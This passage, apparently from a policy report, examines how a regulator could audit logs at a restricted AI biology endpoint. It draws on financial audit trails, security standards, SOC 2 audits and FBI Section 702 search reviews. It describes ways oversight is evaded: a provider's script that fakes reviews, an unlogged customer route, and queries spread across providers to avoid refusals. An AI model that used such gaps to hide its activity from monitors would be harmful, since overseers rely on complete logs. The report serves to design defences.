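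The database links each order's records into a single history. Suppose a customer orders 1,000 shares through a broker, which passes the order to an exchange. The broker reports that it received the order and sent it on, and the exchange reports that the order arrived and what happened to it. Software matches these reports and gives them all the same number. If one firm's report is missing, the gap may therefore be detectable from another firm's report.

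The SEC required the exchanges and FINRA to plan the system in 2012 and approved their plan in 2016. In July 2024, they reported that the system was fully working. The plan had allowed for 58 billion records a day, but in 2024 the system took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day.

The SEC had estimated the annual cost at about $55.8 million. The initial budget for 2025 was over $248 million, and the 2026 budget, after several cuts, is about $156 million. At 2024's volume, the 2025 budget comes to about $1.60 per million events. At that rate, logging the biology endpoint's million calls a day would cost less than $600 a year, but security, software and staff would cost far more than storage.

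The exchanges and brokers have argued for years over who should pay for the CAT. FINRA (2026) filed for new fees on brokers to cover their share of the costs from May to December 2026. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, complains of "insular decision making" by the exchanges that run the system. An AI regulator that ordered providers to build a shared database could expect similar disputes, particularly if the companies that designed it could pass the costs on to others.

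#### Who may search it

Only regulatory staff at the SEC, the exchanges and FINRA may use the database, and only for surveillance and other regulatory work. Private litigants can't use it, and exchanges can't use their competitors' data commercially, though an exchange can use the data it reported itself. The system requires individual logins, limits access by role, and records how people use it.

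These controls have not resolved concerns about misuse. In 2026 the SEC asked the public how to stop officials from looking people up out of personal, competitive or political animosity. It also asked what should happen to data after someone downloads it, since the central system's controls may no longer apply. A regulator with a copy of every AI provider's log would have to answer both questions.

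#### Removing names from the database

The original plan included customers' names, addresses and other personal details. The American Securities Association, an industry group, argued that collecting them violated the Fourth Amendment. Its president called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). In July 2026 the group cited a leak of SEC case files as evidence of the danger (Randall, 2026, *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*). The leak involved the SEC, one of the agencies that can search the database, but not the database itself.

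The SEC removed the personal data in stages:

1. In March 2020 it let the exchanges stop collecting individuals' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers.
2. In February 2025 it exempted the names, addresses and years of birth of individuals in the US.
3. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent, extended them to foreign individuals and companies, and allowed the exchanges to delete such details already in the database.

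Regulators can still follow one customer's trades across several brokers because each customer has a number in the system. To get a name, they have to ask a broker through a blue sheet or a separate request. The database is now a compromise between the two designs. Trading records are held centrally while the firms keep customers' identities, much like the arrangement suggested earlier for researchers' names.

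#### Its position in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to run the database itself. It would repeal the rule that requires the exchanges to maintain the database, ask Congress for funding, and have firms report largely the same data to the SEC or a body it appoints. The 29 exchanges and associations that now govern the system would lose that role, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The proposal is open for comment until 25 January 2027.

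The existing system has also faced lawsuits. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down an order on how to fund it, and industry groups brought another funding challenge in March 2026. A separate class action in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the database at all. In February a judge put that case on hold until mid-July.

Despite the criticism, few large participants want to abolish the database. FINRA (2026) told the SEC that a consolidated audit trail is essential to overseeing the markets. Most of the debate is now about who controls it, who pays for it and how much data it should contain.

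An AI regulator could also copy the November proposal's clock rules. Most business clocks would have to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time, while clocks used only for manual orders could be off by up to a second. Firms would check them before the market opened and again during the day, and keep the results for at least three years. The biology provider's 24-hour rule doesn't need 50-millisecond precision, but a one-second limit and a record of clock checks would stop the provider from blaming late reviews on a faulty clock.

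### Which design suits the biology endpoint

The table compares the two designs for a regulator that oversees the biology provider and, later, perhaps several others.

| Question | Provider keeps the log | Central body collects the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly can the regulator find late reviews? | After a request to the provider | Whenever it runs a search |
| Can the provider guess what the regulator suspects? | Often, from the request | No |
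| Can the regulator see attempts spread over several providers? | Only by combining their logs | Yes, if customers have common numbers |
| What could one breach expose? | One provider's records | Every provider's records |
| Can the regulator find calls that nobody logged? | Only with outside evidence | Only with outside evidence |
| What would it need first? | A standard format and legal access | A shared system, funding and agreed customer numbers |

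The provider should keep the log while there are only a few restricted endpoints. The hourly log heads already make later changes detectable, and the provider could deliver a week's metadata within a day, so the regulator would gain little by also holding a copy.

The best argument for a central database is that no single firm sees all of a trader's activity. US rules give special reporting duties to large traders, including anyone who trades $20 million of shares in a day. Someone who trades $12 million through each of two brokers passes that threshold, but neither broker can tell from its own records. One industry group told the SEC that its database could easily find such traders.

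A person trying to get a dangerous answer from AI models could do the same. If someone made 30 attempts at each of ten providers, each provider would see only 30 of the 300 refusals. A central file could reveal the pattern without holding any conversations. For each refused or flagged call, it would need only the time, the class of request and a customer number shared by all the providers. If each of the ten providers had 4,900 flags a day, the file would grow by 49,000 records a day, or about 100 megabytes at two kilobytes each.

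Such a file would be much less useful against someone who split a project into harmless-looking questions, because no classifier would flag them. To find that person, the regulator would have to collect nearly all calls and probably much of the text, with all the risks of a complete database. It seems better to start with flagged calls and see whether the regulator learns anything from them.

### Where trades and prompts differ

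Financial records are easier to check than AI logs because they have standard fields. A blue sheet lists the security, date, quantity, price, account and transaction type. A program can add up the quantities and compare them with another firm's figures. The biology log's metadata can be almost as orderly, but a prompt is free text that someone has to read and judge. Two competent readers may disagree about it.

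Several organisations also keep independent records of each trade. If a broker left a purchase out of its books, the seller's broker, the exchange and the clearing house would still have a record of it. The clearing house settles trades between firms and produces a daily report of each member's volume. These organisations don't all benefit from the same omission, and the buyer wants the shares, so a hidden trade is likely to leave figures that don't match.

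A call to the biology model may involve only the provider and one customer. If both want to hide it, as with the 401st customer, there may be no independent record of the call. Payments and network traffic can still supply some evidence, but there is no equivalent of a financial clearing house to count the model's responses.

The off-channel messages resemble prompts more closely than trades do. They were free text, the firm had no copy, and both the sender and the recipient could delete them. The SEC found them because some people had kept their messages and because firms, under pressure, searched employees' phones. If the biology regulator suspected an unlogged customer, it would need similar powers to obtain records from the customer and individual staff, as well as from the provider.

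## What security audits and audits of intelligence searches show

Financial rules mainly require firms to keep records and hand them over. Security standards also require companies to review their own logs, and many companies hire an outside auditor to check that they do. The FBI is checked more strictly when it searches intercepted messages for information about Americans. Justice Department lawyers read the written reason for every such search that FBI staff label correctly.

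### Three security standards

Contracts with banks and card networks require companies that handle card data to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The security rule under HIPAA, a US health-privacy law, covers hospitals, insurers and their suppliers. US federal agencies must use NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

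| | PCI DSS, Requirement 10 | HIPAA security rule | NIST SP 800-53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Each person's access to card data, administrators' actions, failed logins, access to the logs, stopping or pausing a log | Activity in systems that hold electronic health information | Events the organisation selects |
| Protection | Access only for those who need it, prompt backup to a server or medium that is hard to alter, software that detects changes | No method specified for logs | Protection from unauthorised access, change and deletion (AU-9); options include write-once media, cryptography and two-person approval |
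| Review | Daily for the most important systems | "Regularly" | At an interval the organisation sets |
| Retention | 12 months, with the latest three ready for immediate analysis | Six years for required documentation; no explicit period for logs | A period the organisation sets |

The biology provider could usefully copy the PCI DSS rule on pausing a log. If an engineer switched off the logging software for an hour, the log would record when it stopped and restarted. The rule would not reveal the 401st customer's route, because logging was never switched on there. Card companies can also find breaches without the logs. When thieves use stolen card numbers, banks can trace the fraudulent purchases back to a shop where all the victims had paid. The biology regulator has no such evidence, because nobody sees an unexpected charge when a model answers a question it should have refused.

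HIPAA requires organisations to record activity and to review the records. Memorial Healthcare System, a Florida hospital group, paid $5.5 million in 2017 to settle a case in which someone had used the login of a former employee at an affiliated doctor's office every day for a year, reaching the records of 80,000 people. Memorial had not regularly reviewed its activity records, although its own risk analyses had identified the danger. A regulator should therefore ask the biology provider for evidence that someone reads the log. HIPAA's wording is loose because it has to suit both a village dentist and a hospital chain. An AI regulator would have only a few restricted endpoints to supervise, so it can specify which events must be reviewed and by when.

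Two controls in the NIST catalogue would have made the false reviews at the biology endpoint harder to create. AC-5 requires an organisation to separate duties that one person could abuse, for example by not giving audit functions to the people who administer access. The engineer who maintains the provider's review software should therefore not control its log. AU-10, which NIST assigns to high-impact systems, requires "irrefutable evidence" that a person, or a program acting for that person, did something. The provider could give each reviewer a small hardware key and require a button press to sign each review. A signature wouldn't prove that the reviewer had read the conversation, but the Sunday-night script would have needed someone to press an absent reviewer's key 1,400 times.

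NIST leaves many values blank for the organisation to fill in. In a federal agency, a senior official is accountable for those choices. A provider under suspicion could choose a short retention period and a narrow list of events, so the regulator should set these values itself.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

Business customers often ask a cloud company for a SOC 2 report, which an accounting firm prepares under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 2 report covers a period, often six or twelve months, and takes three steps:

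1. The company's management describes the service and asserts in writing that its controls were well designed and worked throughout the period.
2. The auditor interviews staff, inspects documents and tests samples of the company's records.
3. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls provided reasonable assurance that the company met its commitments, and lists the tests and any exceptions.

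A control is a routine, such as having a person review every flag within 24 hours. The auditor gives an opinion on the routine because checking every event would cost too much and customers mainly want to know whether the company is well run. The auditor can give a favourable opinion and still list exceptions.

The biology endpoint produces about 1.8 million flags a year. A random sample of 60 would have an under 5% chance of including any of the 1,365 false reviews from that Sunday night, and even then the auditor might accept the false record. Covering a whole period is still worth borrowing, because a provider can't prepare for it as it could for a one-day inspection. Sampling is a poor way to check that only approved organisations have access, because a program can check every record.

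The audited company chooses and pays the auditor, and decides which systems the report describes. The biology provider could leave the 401st customer's route out of the description, and the auditor's opinion on everything else might still be accurate.

One well-documented example of a misleading clean result comes from a PCI DSS assessment, not a SOC 2 report. In April 2008, assessors found Heartland Payment Systems, a US card processor, compliant. Intruders had entered its corporate network a few months earlier and went on to steal data from well over 100 million cards. Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, later called the assessments "of no value whatsoever".

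Carr had an obvious interest in blaming the assessors, who depend on what a company shows them. But Visa's response was also unsatisfactory. It decided after the breach that Heartland had not been compliant, and said investigators had never found a breached company that was compliant at the time. If every breach leads to that conclusion, customers can learn very little from a certificate in advance.

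### Audit guidelines for AI companies

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has written instructions for auditors of companies that develop AI models. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) call for an independent assessment at least once a year. Among other things, auditors check that the company:

- stores logs in write-once or append-only form "where feasible";
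- records who looked at a log, when, and which data they saw;
- logs failed attempts as well as successful ones;
- gets an alert when log records stop arriving;
- can trace responses that its safety systems flagged, blocked or changed.

The guidelines also call for logging the content and metadata of every input and output, with the model version and a confidence score for each output. These logs would cover much of the record proposed earlier for the biology endpoint.

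However, auditors also have to check that input logs contain no sensitive research data unless the company needs it to improve the model and protects it properly. Nearly every prompt at the biology endpoint is sensitive research, and the regulator wants it for oversight. These instructions conflict, so an auditor could criticise the provider either for keeping the prompts or for deleting them. The regulator would have to resolve the conflict first, for example by requiring the provider to keep flagged and sampled calls.

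A more useful instruction appears under software development. Before choosing a sample, the auditor gets a full inventory of the company's models and checks it against training records, code repositories and deployment systems. A regulator could do the same with routes to the biology model. If the deployment system showed two routes and the logging software covered only one, the inspector would find the unlogged route without seeing any of the 401st customer's calls.

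Most of the logging checks start with interviews of the responsible staff, then review documents the company supplies. The Cloud Security Alliance asks for cryptographic or write-once protection of critical logs, but its logging checks don't require an outside witness to hold log heads. A regulator who suspects the management would have to add that requirement.

### The email log that cost extra

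Microsoft's hosted email service had SOC 2 reports and US government security authorisation when Chinese hackers broke into it in 2023. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, reported in 2024 that the hackers had obtained a key Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks, tokens signed with that key also opened business and government mailboxes. The hackers reached the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

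The State Department was the first to detect the intrusion, on 15 June, and the next day it told Microsoft, which had not detected it. The department's security staff had written a rule that raised an alarm when mail was opened in an unusual way. The rule used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to individual messages. The department had this log because it had bought a more expensive licence. Microsoft did not provide the log to customers on the cheaper one.

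In July 2023 Microsoft agreed to give standard customers more detailed logs at no extra charge. It also raised the default retention period for their logs from 90 to 180 days. The Board recommended that all cloud companies provide such logs by default.

Even keeping logs for 180 days would not have shown how the hackers obtained the key. Microsoft suspected that they got it after an earlier intrusion in 2021, but by 2023 it no longer had logs that could confirm this, and it still did not know how they had got the key when the Board reported. Records about the most sensitive keys, such as the one that signs the biology provider's log heads, should therefore be kept for years.

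The biology provider should likewise give each customer a free, full log of the customer's calls. Like the flags that Anthropic plans to send to customers, the log would help an organisation whose password was stolen but would not expose an organisation that misuses its own account.

### A written reason for every FBI search

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. The collection includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and FBI staff can search it using an American's name, phone number or email address. This is the closest parallel to inspectors opening conversations at the biology endpoint. In both cases, officials read private text and the people who wrote it are unlikely to find out, so a record of the search may be the only way to detect misuse.

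The search must be meant to find foreign intelligence, rest on specific facts suggesting that it will, and avoid retrieving unnecessary material. In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews the programme largely in secret, found that the FBI did not adequately record why its staff searched for Americans. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA already required written explanations. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) describes how the FBI's system changed:

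- In 2019 it began asking for a reason, which staff could pick from a menu.
- In 2021 the court questioned whether choosing from a menu amounted to a statement of facts, and the FBI made staff write the reason in their own words.
- From September 2023, staff had to write it before running the search. Until then they could run the search first, as long as they gave a reason before seeing the results.

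The log now records the search term, the date, the user's identifier and the reason. The two-person rule described earlier also requires inspectors to write their reasons before they look, because it is easy to invent a good reason after finding something interesting.

A single written reason can still cover too many searches. FBI staff once ran a batch search on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign without the facts to justify it. The FBI now requires a lawyer's approval for every batch search. Since April 2024 it has also required approval for each search about an American, except when there is a threat to life.

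Staff copy the lawyer's name and the approval date into the search system by hand, so mistakes can happen. In one case, a user correctly marked seven searches on the approval form as concerning the news media, so the FBI's deputy director also had to approve them. The lawyer approved the form but didn't mention that the deputy director's approval was needed. The user then ran the searches without it and didn't mark them as sensitive in the system. The two-person rule avoids this problem if the software itself collects the second official's signature.

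### Error rates before and after the reforms

The Justice Department's National Security Division, which is independent of the FBI, reads every search that FBI staff label as concerning an American. It takes samples of the others. These are its findings for the year or so after Congress tightened the rules in April 2024:

| Searches reviewed | Number | Broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| All those labelled as concerning Americans, April 2024 to April 2025 | 9,089 | 127 (1.4%) |
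| Random sample of other searches, May and June 2024 | 498 | 4 (0.8%) |
| Other searches at 18 field offices and one headquarters division | 10,667 | 149 (1.4%) |

Many of the errors were minor. Of the 127 searches, 68 failed the legal standard, but 37 of those failed only because someone mistyped a search term. In 18 cases staff had too few facts to justify the search. Another 49 searches went ahead without a lawyer's approval, nearly half of them in the first two months after approval became required.

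The mislabelled searches are more worrying because the lawyers would not have read them as part of their full review. Two of the four errors in the random sample and 64 of the 149 at the field offices were searches for Americans that staff had labelled as something else. Calls that the biology provider's classifier misses could escape review in a similar way, and random samples help in both cases. A sample of 498 gives only a rough estimate, since four errors are consistent with a true error rate from about 0.2% to 2%.

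There are fewer figures from before the reforms. The FBI's internal auditors found 96% compliance after changes in 2021 and 2022, a "14% improvement" on their earlier audit, according to HSToday. The earlier rate was therefore 82% or 84%, depending on whether the improvement is in percentage points. The error rate seems to have fallen from about one search in six to one in 25, and later to about one in 70. The size of the fall is uncertain because different auditors checked different kinds of searches. It is fairly clear that compliance improved, because the surveillance court and the National Security Division also saw improvement.

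The FBI's reported searches about Americans fell even more sharply, from 852,894 in the year to November 2020 to 5,518 in the year to November 2024. The largest drop followed two changes in 2021, when the system stopped including Section 702 data in every search by default and large batches of searches began to need a lawyer's approval. Similarly, an inspector's software could search only metadata unless the inspector asks for the text.

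The count rose again the following year, to 7,413, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). Published counts leave out repeated searches for the same term, which helps explain why lawyers reviewed 9,089 searches over a period roughly similar to the one with a published count of 5,518. A regulator should define what counts as one search before it publishes any totals.

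### The searches nobody counted

In August 2024 the National Security Division learned of a filter in the FBI's main search system. Staff viewing a foreign target's messages could use it to choose from a list of people who had written to that target and read those people's messages. Choosing an American had the same effect as searching for one. But the FBI had not treated the filter as a search, so staff did not have to give a reason or get approval, and the system did not record its use.

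The division's lawyers have no access to the system, but they have sometimes noticed functions like this while watching FBI staff work. An audit of the search log could not have revealed the filter, because the log did not record its uses. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025, changed it to record each use as a search, and later switched it back on.

Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* argues that nobody knows how many searches the FBI ran in 2024 and 2025, or how many broke the rules. That is clearly right, and the 1.4% error rate covers only the searches that the FBI recorded. The lawyers thought most of the unrecorded searches would probably have met the legal standard, because each one narrowed an earlier search. Their reasoning is weaker than it appears, since a good reason to read a foreigner's messages is not necessarily a good reason to pick out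 one American from them.

The problem may have continued. In March 2026 the surveillance court renewed the programme for a year but objected to filter tools at the agencies, according to The American Prospect (2026), which cites The New York Times. The Brennan Center, which favours requiring warrants, says press reports describe a second FBI filter and similar tools at the NSA and the CIA. Outsiders can't check these reports. Wyden (2026), a senator who has read the ruling, told colleagues in June that it was still secret and described "serious abuses". The administration had reportedly appealed, according to a Senate speech in the Congressional Record (2026).

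The biology regulator can avoid this mistake by recording access at the point where text leaves storage. If the software writes a record each time it decrypts a conversation, the log will show the access whether the inspector used a search box, a filter or a link from another page. Engineers may add new ways to find conversations without asking whether each one legally counts as a search. Inspectors and outside auditors should also spend time watching people use the system, as embedded assessors could at an AI company.

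Section 702 expired in June 2026. Collection continues because the court approves it a year at a time, and the law lets each approval run its full term (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The current approval ends on 17 March 2027. In November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing to renew the law before the new Congress arrived, while Wyden and others wanted major reforms first, including a warrant requirement (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). The legal duty to audit every search about an American had ended by 20 April 2026, although the Inspector General's office had urged the Justice Department to continue the audits.

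### Checking inspectors without discouraging them

Lawyers can read the reasons for all 9,089 FBI searches because there are so few. The biology endpoint handles that many calls in about 13 minutes, so nobody could review its traffic the same way. But the inspectors who checked the 24-hour rule unlocked only about 300 conversations, so an outside official could read the reason for unlocking each one.

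Logs need to record rejected requests too. The Inspector General's office recommended that the FBI list all requests for its deputy director to approve sensitive searches, including rejected ones. The FBI declined, arguing that the extra work would not protect anyone's privacy because a rejected request leads to no search. The office replied that a list would help show whether the FBI applied its standards consistently, and that a spreadsheet would be enough. The office has the better argument, because a regulator should want to know if an inspector at the biology endpoint asked five times to read a drug company's conversations and the second official refused each time.

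Strict checks can also discourage people from doing their jobs. Some FBI and Justice Department officials worried that staff were avoiding useful searches because of the paperwork, the constant audits and the fear of punishment, which some employees called "FISA jail". None of the people interviewed who ran searches admitted to holding back, and nobody had studied why the number of searches fell. An inspector who fears discipline over a typing error might leave a suspicious conversation unopened. Almost everyone interviewed thought it would help to have a practice system where staff could learn to write searches without touching real data. The biology regulator could build one from invented conversations, and punish only inspectors who search without a good reason or try to hide what they did.
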